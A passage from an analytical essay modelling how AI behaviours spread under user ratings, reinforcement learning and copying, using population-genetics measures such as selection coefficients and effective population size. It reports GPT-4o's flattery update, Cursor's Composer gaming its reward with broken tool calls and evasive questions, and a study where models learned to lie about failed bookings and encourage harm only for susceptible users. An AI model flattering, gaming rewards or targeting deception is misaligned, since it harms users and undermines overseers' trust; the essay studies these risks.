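| Performance fixes: ten points more deletion (Qi and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.10 | Moderate, because it holds within agents and repositories |
| Performance fixes: including a test change (Qi and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.77 | −0.04, standard error 0.05 | Moderate that the effect is small |
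| Survival of merged code | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown | None |

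## User ratings and acceptance clicks as filters

Users are the only filter for most chatbot replies, which no code reviewer or test suite checks. A user may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, accept or dismiss a suggestion, or just carry on. A click copies nothing by itself, so it becomes selection only if the company uses it to decide how the next version of the model behaves.

### From a click to a changed model

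When users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, they share the conversation up to that point with Anthropic, which keeps it longer than ordinary chats, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026).

Some companies use this feedback only to inform their staff. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for a Copilot feature that suggests a developer's next edit. It tests the most promising ones on a small percentage of real requests and compares how often developers accept or hide the suggestions. The clicks help staff choose between finished models, so a minor behavior is kept or dropped along with the model that has it.

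A company can also use ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how users would rate a reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes this for the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to recognise loved replies, using one million examples in which they had raised the share of loved replies to 10%. They used it alongside two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

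Finally, clicks can train the deployed model directly, without a reward model. The coding tool Cursor trains its model this way, using whether developers accept or reject its suggestions.

### How often users rate, and what they reward

Users rarely rate AI responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 developers who used a chat assistant for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool for reviewing research papers upvoted 1.5% of the AI's comments and downvoted 1.0%. Written praise is about as rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages and points out that satisfied users often just leave, so a lack of feedback doesn't mean a neutral opinion.

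Of the thumbs ratings users gave Claude, 75.7% were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. At a retention rate of about 0.75, a rare variant that always got a positive rating would have an s of at most 0.33. *Who's in Charge?* warns that users who give ratings are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones, so this limit on s applies only to rated replies.

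Negative ratings seem to contain information about quality. Of the downvoted comments in the paper-reviewing tool, 71% were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. Estimating the filter sharpness b also requires the rate of these faults among comments that users upvoted or ignored. Feedback that users express in later messages is more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls it noisy as a learning signal.

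Acceptance also reflects only a developer's first impression, since they may delete the suggestion a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* therefore reports both a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new Copilot model and a 20% increase in the number of characters that developers accepted and then kept. Training on acceptance alone would favour suggestions that look right at a glance.

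### What a rare rating is worth

Suppose users rate 1% of replies, and among rated replies variant A leaves 10% more copies than variant B. If the company also trains on all unrated replies, and rated and unrated replies leave the same number of copies on average, A's overall selection coefficient s is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. If the company trains only on rated replies, s is 0.10, but a million replies yield a sample of only 10,000.

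| Share of replies that users rate | Source of the share | s if the company keeps unrated replies | s if it uses only rated replies | Replies per variant needed to detect the 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Measured, *Reading Between the Lines* | 0.0006 | 0.10 | 57,000 |
| 1% | Assumed | 0.001 | 0.10 | 34,000 |
| 2.5% | Measured, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 0.0025 | 0.10 | 14,000 |

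The 10% advantage in every row is assumed, and the last column uses the earlier figure of 340 decisions per variant at r = 0.7.

Dilution slows selection a hundredfold in the 1% example, but it doesn't necessarily let drift take over. If N_e equals the number of training replies, N_e·s is 1,000 both with dilution (1,000,000 × 0.001) and without it (10,000 × 0.10). But if something else limits N_e, such as having only 100 instruction files as the variants, dilution lowers N_e·s from 10 to 0.1, and which file spreads depends on chance.

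A reward model largely avoids dilution because it scores every reply that the chatbot produces in training, including replies to questions that no user rated. Clicks on 1% of replies can therefore affect all of them. The low rating rate makes the reward model less accurate but doesn't shrink s directly. Raising the share of loved replies to 10%, as the Meta AI project did, shifts only the constant a and doesn't distort b, if the reward model has the logistic form used earlier and the extra examples are a random sample of loved replies.

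A variant can gain an advantage just by being rated more often. If the company trains only on replies with a thumbs up, 1 + s is the ratio of the two variants' rating frequencies multiplied by the ratio of their approval rates. If 1.2% of A's replies and 1.0% of B's get a rating, and 75% of the ratings are positive for both, A has an s of 0.20 although raters like both equally. This could easily happen with Love reactions, which cluster in areas such as bonding with the AI and personal writing, and which users often give to end a conversation warmly. A variant that says goodbye affectionately might then spread without giving better answers.

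### Reinforcement learning as selection

Training on rewards makes some behaviours more probable and others less probable, rather than sorting replies into kept and discarded ones. In the simplest case, a table lists the model's probability of each behaviour in each situation. The advantage A of a behaviour in a situation is its average reward minus the average reward over all behaviours in that situation.

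The natural policy gradient is a training method that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. For a table, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows, one step multiplies each probability π by a simple factor:

π_new(a) = π_old(a) × e^(ηA(a)) / Z

Here η is the step size, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. For tasks with many steps, the paper divides the advantage by 1 − γ, where γ is the weight given to later rewards. A single reply with an immediate rating doesn't need this division. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) uses the plain form above.

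Z is the same for all behaviours in a situation, so it cancels when one divides the new probability of behaviour a by that of behaviour b. Their odds change by a factor of e^(η(A_a − A_b)), which plays the role of 1 + s:

s = e^(η(A_a − A_b)) − 1

Suppose a thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as 0. If users approve of 77% of A's replies and 70% of B's, the advantages differ by 0.07. With an assumed step size of 0.1, s is 0.007 per training step. Discarding every disliked reply would give an s of 0.77/0.70 − 1, or 0.10, per round. A training step can therefore select much more weakly than a filter using the same ratings, but training usually involves many steps.

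When the steps become very small, the update turns into the replicator equation, the standard description of selection without mutation, in which each behaviour's share grows at a rate equal to its share times its advantage. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that this limit concerns the learning rate rather than population size. A single model in training can therefore follow this equation without a population of models.

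*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the ordinary policy gradient, which works on the model's parameters directly, multiplies each behaviour's advantage by that behaviour's probability, so rare behaviours increase slowly even if they are much better. With two behaviours, one with share p, the change in log odds is 2p(1 − p) times the change under the natural gradient.

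| Share of the better behaviour | s per step, natural gradient | s per step, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.0002 |

These values are calculated assuming η(A_a − A_b) = 0.1. Going from one reply in a thousand to half of all replies takes about 69 steps with the natural gradient and about 5,000 with the ordinary one. This matters for the claim about scheming because a new behaviour that arises by chance starts out rare.

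### What changes when behaviours share weights

A language model uses the same weights in every situation, unlike a table, which has a separate entry for each. A training step that makes a behaviour more likely in one situation can therefore also change behaviour in others, where nobody rewarded anything. The formula for s can't predict those side effects.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters with about equal probability. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refused those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the opposite. The questions differed only in their labels. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions with label A, and the model began to answer as Alice almost every time.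 Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on label B.

Selection had acted on Alice's traits together, so her refusals came with her correct answers. In another experiment, which labelled tasks by year, training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on 2027 tasks. Frequent retraining on recent use might therefore keep missing a behaviour that appears only in new situations. But Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately trained these linked behaviours into the model. They describe their results as existence proofs and don't expect them to resemble natural failures closely.

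In their mathematical analysis, training with the ordinary gradient also differs from ordinary selection. If two policies earn the same highest reward, training further increases the frequency of the initially more common one relative to the other, whereas the relative frequencies of two variants with equal fitness would change only by drift.

### An s for goblins

The best public data on a trait that a reward signal amplified come from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains how the company's models came to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

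OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. That ratio isn't a selection coefficient, because the personality's instructions also asked for playful language.

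The growth figures give a rough estimate of s. While a trait is rare, its share changes by a factor of f(1 + s) each generation, so we can estimate s from relative growth without knowing the absolute frequency. If each release is one generation, copying is perfect (f = 1), and the whole increase is due to selection, s is 1.75 for "goblin" and 0.52 for "gremlin". But a release involves many training steps, and if we assume 1,000 of them, "goblin" would need an s of only about 0.001 per step.

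Both estimates are probably too high. OpenAI looked at these words because a safety researcher had already noticed them, and people notice the words that happen to increase a lot. Any change in what users asked for, or in how many chose the Nerdy personality, would also be counted as selection. The audit of the reward makes it unlikely that the whole increase was chance. But it shows only how often creature words scored higher, not by how much, so A is unknown and the formula for s can't be used to check the estimates.

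Mentions of goblins also increased during training in conversations without the Nerdy personality, where the reward didn't apply. They grew by nearly the same relative proportion as under Nerdy. If behaviours in different contexts were selected independently, the selection coefficient s would be zero in those conversations.

OpenAI also describes how models may have inherited the habit. Models produced creature metaphors during reinforcement learning, and some of these outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. That model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase doesn't show that the habit could persist without the reward. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered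 creature words out of the training data.

The trait was easy to notice and mostly harmless, yet about four months passed between the first investigation in November 2025 and the retirement of the Nerdy personality in March. A less noticeable trait could presumably last longer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to a trait that OpenAI did not want. An update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on these ratings.

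Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several changes, along with others involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

A modest change in weighting can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on predicted thumbs. If thumbs make up 20% of the total reward, flattery has a disadvantage of 0.06. If they make up 40%, it has an advantage of 0.08. With a step size of 0.1, s changes from −0.006 to 0.008, so training goes from suppressing flattery to favoring it. The sign changes when thumbs reach about 29% of the total.

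OpenAI used ratings both to train the updated model and as one of the measures in a test with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such a test can't correct for training on ratings if both favour the same trait. OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, but none of those it required before deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

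The rollout started on Thursday, April 24. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. Flattery had spread to a product with 500 million weekly users, and the company removed it within days. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, so the generation time for selection through these releases is about ten weeks. In its posts, OpenAI doesn't say how common flattery was before or after the update, so the posts support a positive s for flattery but aren't enough to estimate its value.

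The case is good evidence that ratings can select for a trait that pleases users but harms them. It is much weaker evidence about concealment, because the flattery was obvious to users.

### Cursor's online training

Cursor trains on clicks much more often. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next edit, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

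A simplified version of Cursor's reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

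The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, developers therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement in acceptance rate came from not showing suggestions that developers would have rejected. The 28% is the change in the model's average retention over an unstated number of updates, so it isn't the selection coefficient s for any particular behaviour.

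If Cursor trained a model without a break at 1.5 to 2 hours per step, the model could take roughly 5,000 steps in a year. A trait with a constant s of 0.001 per step would then grow from 0.1% of outputs to about 13%. With one update every ten weeks and the same s per update, it would still be at 0.1% after a year. The fast case overstates selection, because Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe an ordinary policy gradient, which selects more weakly for rare behaviours.

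Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs tests before releasing the new version. In a test on real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If these percentages are relative changes, the new version had an s of 0.023 over the old one, measured by whether edits remain. Jackson and colleagues call the reward noisy and say training needs large batches to make progress.

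Composer also learned to exploit the reward in two ways, both of which Cursor found and fixed. One involved invalid tool calls, such as malformed commands to read a file. Cursor had discarded examples containing them, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the agent succeeds on 20% of such tasks. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. With a natural gradient and a step size of 0.1, breaking the call has a selection coefficient s of about 0.06 per step. Cursor removed this advantage by counting broken calls as failures.

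The other exploit is closer to strategic behaviour: Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking questions is often reasonable, so no single reply looked wrong. Cursor noticed the problem because the overall editing rate was falling, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated environment, so each attempted exploit becomes a bug report. This is a fair point about exploits that make the product worse in ways users notice, but it applies less to those that users like, as the GPT-4o update showed, or those that leave every monitored number unchanged. Jackson and colleagues also expect agents to work longer before users respond, which would make feedback less frequent but more informative. For selection, that would mean fewer rewards over the same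 period, each based more on the finished result.

### Models that learned whom to deceive

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further than any of these commercial cases in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an experiment with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that showed almost no problematic behaviour in most of their scenarios. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled especially good and bad ones with a simulated thumbs up or down, and trained the model on those labels. New behaviour came only from random sampling of the model's own replies, so this experiment matches the claim about random variation and filters more closely than most.

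Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, a booking tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or become violent, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their personality and encouraged harm only when talking to them. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful encouragement raises approval from 50% to 90% among susceptible users but lowers it from 70% to 20% among everyone else. A model that encourages harm with everyone then has an s of −0.69 relative to an honest model. One that encourages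 it only with the susceptible 2% has an s of 0.011 overall, but 0.8 in the conversations where its behaviour differs.

This explains why such a small minority was enough. In the tabular model, selection acts separately in each situation, so having few susceptible users reduces the number of examples but not the advantage in those examples. The model only needs to distinguish the situations.

Countermeasures helped less than Williams and colleagues expected. Mixing in general safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data, probably because it didn't cover the situations in which manipulation was rewarded. Gilestro found the same limit for real data that covered only some topics. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking agent stopped falsely reporting successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, a subtler deception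 that had the highest reward once the lies were filtered out. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference from the original model, and they showed none when 2% of users were gameable.

The study's main weakness is that language models simulated the user feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback doesn't represent real users in every scenario, but find it plausible for certain minorities of users. They saw models justify harmful advice in their written reasoning by appealing to the user's well-being, but caution that this reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The models' deception targeted users and earned an immediate reward, so it doesn't show a model hiding a long-term goal from its developers.

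Later evidence supports parts of this result. The GPT-4o update indicates that thumbs ratings from real users can reward agreeable replies, and Composer's broken tool calls and evasive questions show that a deployed commercial model can learn to game real users' feedback. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrate that rewards in one context can select a policy that behaves badly in another. None of these cases shows a commercial model learning to single out susceptible users. A company could look for this by comparing a new version's replies to different groups of users in the conversations that supplied its ratings. An average over all users would mostly hide a behaviour that affects only 2% of them.

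## The number of independent variants

A single model in training can shift towards better-rated replies without a population of models. By contrast, people or agents copy some instruction files, memories and released models and drop others. For these units, selection needs a supply of new variants and an effective population size, N_e, large enough that chance doesn't determine which variants spread (N_e|s| well above 1).

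The number of running agents determines neither the number of variants nor N_e. Running more sessions of one model adds no variants unless a session writes something new that later sessions copy. N_e depends on how evenly copying is spread across the variants.

Suppose 1,000 projects copy instruction files every quarter, and 1% of the copies gain a new line. This produces ten new variants per quarter, whichever files the teams prefer to copy, but how much variety lasts depends on N_e. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* gives the long-run diversity of a trait under no selection as θ = 2N_eμ, where μ is the probability that a copy introduces a new variant. Here θ is 20 if N_e is 1,000, and 0.2 if N_e is 10. In the standard model behind this formula, two randomly chosen files have the same version with probability 1/(1 + θ), so about 5% of pairs match when N_e is 1,000, and 83% when it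 is 10.

### Unequal copying

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, adapt N_e to traits that people learn from one another. If the population keeps its size and each individual carries one variant, then

N_e = (N − 1) / σ²

where N is the head count and σ² is the variance in the number of copies each individual leaves. When everyone copies at random, the variance is about 1 and N_e is close to N. Now suppose that 100 out of a million files leave 10,000 copies each and the rest leave none. The average is still one copy per file, but the variance is about 10,000, so the million files drift like a population of 100.

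The same variance sets the upper limit on selection. In the earlier example of a library with a retention rate of 0.7 and a few popular files, it was 6.1, so 1,000 such files would have an N_e of about 160. Concentrated copying raises the ceiling on s and also the noise that s has to overcome. (Strictly, σ² should exclude differences in copying that the trait itself causes, but for a rare trait with a small advantage this hardly changes the result.)

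Deffner and colleagues also work out what happens if everyone else copies from only R individuals, drawn afresh each generation. N_e is then R. If 1,000 projects all copy from ten files, N_e is ten, and adding another thousand projects doesn't change it. If the ten files were permanent templates, new variants would be even less likely to spread, because a new line in any of the other 990 files would disappear at the next round of copying unless someone made that file a template.

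In nature, N_e can be a tiny fraction of the head count, N. Akita (2019), in *Nearly unbiased estimator of contemporary effective mother size*, cites estimates between a thousandth and a millionth of N for highly fertile marine species, in which a few families can produce most of the surviving young. Software is similar, since a popular file can be copied any number of times with almost no effort. But N_e can also exceed N. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, this happened when individuals learned mainly from their neighbours, which spread the copying more evenly than chance would. Networks with a few very well-connected members had the opposite effect.

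When the number of files grows, the effective population size depends on how it is measured. If 100 files become 1,000 through random copying, two copies are as likely to share a parent as in a population of 100, but variant frequencies fluctuate only as much as in a population of 1,000. To compare selection with drift, a company needs the size based on frequencies, which is (N − 1)k² / σ² for an average of k copies per file.

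The estimate also depends on when N_e is measured. When Deffner and colleagues made a simulated population start strongly preferring common variants, N_e dropped at once. It then recovered as one variant took over, because it no longer mattered whom individuals copied once almost everyone carried the same variant. A company that measures N_e only after a habit has become universal could greatly overestimate its value during the habit's spread.

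With complete records of who copied what, σ² is easy to calculate. Akita's method needs only a sample. It takes n offspring from one generation and counts the pairs that share a mother. The estimate of N_e is

(number of pairs + 1) / (pairs sharing a mother + 1)

For instruction files, the "mother" is the file that a team copied. A sample of 50 files has 1,225 pairs. If 12 of those pairs share a mother, N_e is about 1,226/13, or 94, with a relative error of roughly 27%. Akita found that keeping the bias below 10% requires sampling about 22 offspring if N_e is 100, and about 216 if it is 10,000. The estimate is too low if the sample contains too many relatives, for example because all the files came from one department. In a growing population, the estimator gives the smaller of the two values because it counts shared mothers.

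### Narrow steps

N_e also changes over time, and the smallest values dominate. In each generation, drift shrinks diversity by a factor of 1 − 1/N_i, where N_i is the effective size in that generation. Multiplying these factors over t generations gives roughly e^(−Σ1/N_i), so a constant population with the same total drift has a size equal to the harmonic mean:

N_e = t / (1/N_1 + 1/N_2 + … + 1/N_t)

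Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that fell to 10 individuals for one generation, ten generations ago. Its effective size is about 92, the harmonic mean of nine generations at 1,000 and one at 10.

A company's release process can have the same effect. Suppose teams copy 1,000 instruction files at random every week, and twice a year the company replaces them all with copies of five. Over 26 weeks, N_e is 26/(25/1,000 + 1/5), or about 116. A line with an s of 0.01 then has an N_e·s of 1.2, compared with 10 without the replacement. Running a million files in the other 25 weeks would raise N_e only to 130. To make selection more reliable, the company would have to keep more than five files at each replacement.

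For whole models, the bottleneck is often a single release. If a company builds several candidates and keeps only one, all variation among them is lost in one step, and every user gets the chosen candidate's quirks.

### Harmless habits as markers

When nobody recorded which files came from which, one can estimate N_e from random changes in the frequency of traits that don't affect copying, such as whether a file spells "behaviour" with a "u". Geneticists do this with neutral markers and call it the temporal method. *The Limits to Estimating Population-Genetic Parameters with Temporal Data* explains that drift depends on 1/N_e when individuals carry one copy of each marker, and that the observed changes must be corrected for sampling error.

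The formula follows from adding up the sources of variance. Let p be a habit's frequency at the start. Over t generations, drift contributes a variance of about p(1 − p)t/N_e, if t is much smaller than N_e. Measuring the frequency on S₀ files at the start and on S_t files at the end adds about p(1 − p)/S₀ and p(1 − p)/S_t. Dividing the total by p(1 − p) gives the expected standardised change F, which is t/N_e + 1/S₀ + 1/S_t. Solving for N_e gives

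N_e = t / (F − 1/S₀ − 1/S_t)

F can be calculated from data as the average, over many habits, of (x − y)² / [(x + y)/2 − xy], where x and y are a habit's measured frequencies at the start and end. The denominator estimates p(1 − p).

Suppose F is 0.05 after four rounds of copying, with 100 files in each sample. N_e is then 4/(0.05 − 0.02), or 133. If F were 0.03, N_e would be 400, and an F of 0.02 or below would give no meaningful estimate. Akita saw this problem in simulations with a true N_e of 10,000 and samples of 100 taken nine generations apart. Drift contributed only 0.0009 to F, compared with 0.02 from sampling, and some estimates were negative.

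A company that can count every file avoids the sampling terms, and the formula becomes N_e = t/F. The remaining uncertainty depends on the number of habits. With 20 independent habits, each either present or absent, the relative error is about √(2/20), or 32%. But habits in the same file are passed on together, so they aren't fully independent. The company can instead treat the whole file as one marker and each version as a form of it, as biologists do with mitochondrial DNA, which animals inherit as a unit from their mothers.

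*Time-series analysis reveals genetic responses to intensive management of razorback sucker* (Dowling, Turner and colleagues, 2013) tracked such markers for 15 years in an endangered fish. The number of adults fell sevenfold, yet mitochondrial diversity rose. Conservationists had been collecting young fish from the wild and raising them in captivity. These fish came from many parents, whereas a hatchery might have bred from a few. The number of parents that contribute can evidently matter more for diversity than the number of adults alive.

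The method also requires neutral habits, and a harmless habit can still be under selection. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins increasingly often because a reward favoured creature words. Selection on a marker usually increases F, so using goblin mentions as a marker would have made N_e look too small. Reinvention makes N_e look too large if the base model keeps adding the same phrase to new files at a steady rate, because the phrase's frequency then fluctuates less.

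### Eight agents and eight hundred

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, uses a naming game experiment to show how a larger population can make a random outcome predictable. In each step, one randomly chosen agent sends another a label for an object, and the recipient adds the label to its memory. There is no correct label and no reward. When the labels were Dog and Cat, the winner varied from run to run with eight GPT-4o agents, but Cat won consistently with 800.

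In Tanaka's mathematical model, each agent holds a probability for each label. The speaker draws m labels from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards them. A small bias h raises the log odds of one label whenever an agent speaks. If both labels start out equally common, the favoured one wins with a probability of approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

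The change from a lottery to selection therefore happens at a population size of about

N_c ~ α / (m|h|)

up to a constant factor. For example, with assumed values of h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and m = 1, N_c is about 50. The favoured label wins 54% of the time with eight agents, 73% with 50, and more than 99.99% with 800.

This is the usual balance between selection and drift under other names. Comparing Tanaka's equations with those for random copying gives an s per round of roughly αh and an N_e of roughly mN/α², so N_e·s is roughly mNh/α. N_e is higher when messages have more labels, because they are less noisy, and when α is smaller, because each agent then averages over many messages.

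Tanaka checked the model's other predictions with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using groups of 2 to 32 agents and three meaningless labels. As predicted, the early drift towards agreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the group size, and the number of interactions until consensus was roughly proportional to that square. In groups of four GPT-4o agents, sending more labels per message slowed the drift in proportion. These tests had only five or ten runs per setting, and every agent could talk to every other. If a company's agents mostly read a few shared files, their N_e would be much smaller than the number of agents.

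All 800 agents were copies of one model and had only two labels to choose from. Their N_e was large but their supply of variants was tiny, so a large fleet of identical agents can be very good at amplifying a weak preference and still have almost nothing to select from. The preference for Cat came from the model itself, not from a filter. A company could look for such preferences by asking fresh agents to choose, but detecting an h of 0.01 at two standard errors would take about 160,000 choices. A large fleet can therefore respond reliably to a bias that ordinary testing would miss.

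Agreement among agents isn't evidence of selection, because one label tends to win even when none has an advantage. In the limit where listeners simply copy, each label's chance of winning equals its initial share. If every agent in a company has come to skip the same test, someone has to rerun the process from the same starting point to find out whether the outcome was predictable.

Population size can also change s itself. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, simulated imitation among five commercial models that had played a game in groups of six, where players had to contribute enough to a shared pool to avoid a possible catastrophe. In a population of six, which formed a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, because the lowest contributor in a group always keeps the most. In a population of 30 split into random groups, it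 favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. A model's earnings depended on the others in its group, so this reversal isn't evidence that drift was weaker in the larger population.

### Drift in reused text

Text also drifts when models write it and later models learn from it. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) analyses this with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. In the simplest version, the model learns only how common each word is and writes M new words, which replace the whole corpus. Riis proves that this is exactly Wright-Fisher sampling, the random copying that Gilestro also used to model retraining. A word with frequency p is missing from the new text with probability (1 − p)^M.

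Replacing a smaller fraction of the corpus in each update slows drift and selection equally if the filter acts only on the new text. When a fraction ρ of the corpus is new, the variance of a word's frequency is ρ²p(1 − p)/M, so N_e is M/ρ² per update. For a corpus of fixed size C, M is ρC and N_e is C/ρ. Replacing 10% at a time therefore makes N_e ten times as large as the corpus, but it also reduces s to a tenth of its usual value, so N_e·s stays the same.

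Long patterns tend to disappear before the words in them, because each pattern is rarer than its words. Riis shows this with a model that started from stories by Arthur Conan Doyle and repeatedly learned and generated 120,000 words. Over ten generations, rare three-word sequences vanished and the text became more generic. A behaviour that depends on a long passage of instructions would be at similar risk if agents kept rewriting the passage from memory.

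Filters can preserve such structure. In Riis's theory, the corpus loses every pattern longer than the models' context if the filter only passes on text that resembles what the models already write, but some of those patterns persist indefinitely if the filter selects for qualities that require them. Riis doesn't claim that today's language models behave like n-gram models, so the loss probabilities are better read as a baseline than as a forecast.

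### How much the outputs differ

The supply of variants depends on how differently agents behave. Statisticians have a formula for a related problem. If n measurements have the same variance and an average correlation c, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent measurements. The denominator is the factor that earlier enlarged the variance when one reviewer made many decisions. With 30,000 agents and c = 0.1, both assumed, the result is about 10. Adding more agents barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/c.

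This is an analogy and not an estimate of N_e, because the formula doesn't include copying. The 30,000 agents could have an N_e near 30,000 if they copied one another's files at random, or 1 if they all copied the same file. The formula also describes averages, but safety may depend on a single unusual agent. If 29,999 agents behave identically and one doesn't, the average similarity is almost perfect, but selection could still favour the variant that differs.

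Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, measure variety within a model more directly. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 selfish and 512 cooperative strategies for each of three games, then recorded how every strategy responded to every possible history of a short game. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is close to k if the strategies vary equally in k independent directions, so a thousand strategies that differ only in how often they cooperate would score about 1. They also compared the gap between selfish and cooperative strategies with the variation within each group. Gemini had the smallest relative gap in all three games, so changing its instructions from selfish to cooperative produced the least distinct behaviour.

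The same study simulated 512 users who copied more successful peers. They could copy a peer's choice of model and the selfish or cooperative instruction given to it, but not the strategy the model wrote. Only six variants could therefore spread among the users, even though the models had written thousands of strategies.

Models from different companies can also behave alike. In the game that Huynh and colleagues used, four of five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four kept contributing when there was no risk and nothing to gain. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered made most of them contribute less when there was no risk. Agents from five companies may therefore add fewer than five distinct behaviours, though instructions can add some variety within a single model.

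Both studies used games, so neither gives a value of c for agents working on real code. A company could estimate one by giving many agents the same tasks and scoring the traits it cares about. The estimate would depend on the comparison group, because replies from one model may look nearly identical next to those of a varied group of people but quite diverse when compared only with one another.

Agents that think alike produce fewer distinct variants, but they produce the common ones repeatedly. As in the earlier example of the 100 files, this repetition makes an advantageous variant much more likely to take over. Low diversity therefore offers little protection against a habit that the base model already tends to produce.

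### Model families on Hugging Face

The largest public record of AI ancestry is on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models there and traces which ones descend from which. It uses the models' metadata and descriptions as a substitute for genes and finds that members of the same family resemble each other significantly, which is evidence of inheritance. Estimating N_e also requires the number of descendants each model leaves, and the calculations below show how much the estimate depends on that number. They assume that a small group of models shares all the descendants equally and that the total stays the same.

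| Models that leave descendants (assumed) | Descendants of each | Variance σ² | N_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186,000 (10%) | 10 | 9 | 207,000 |
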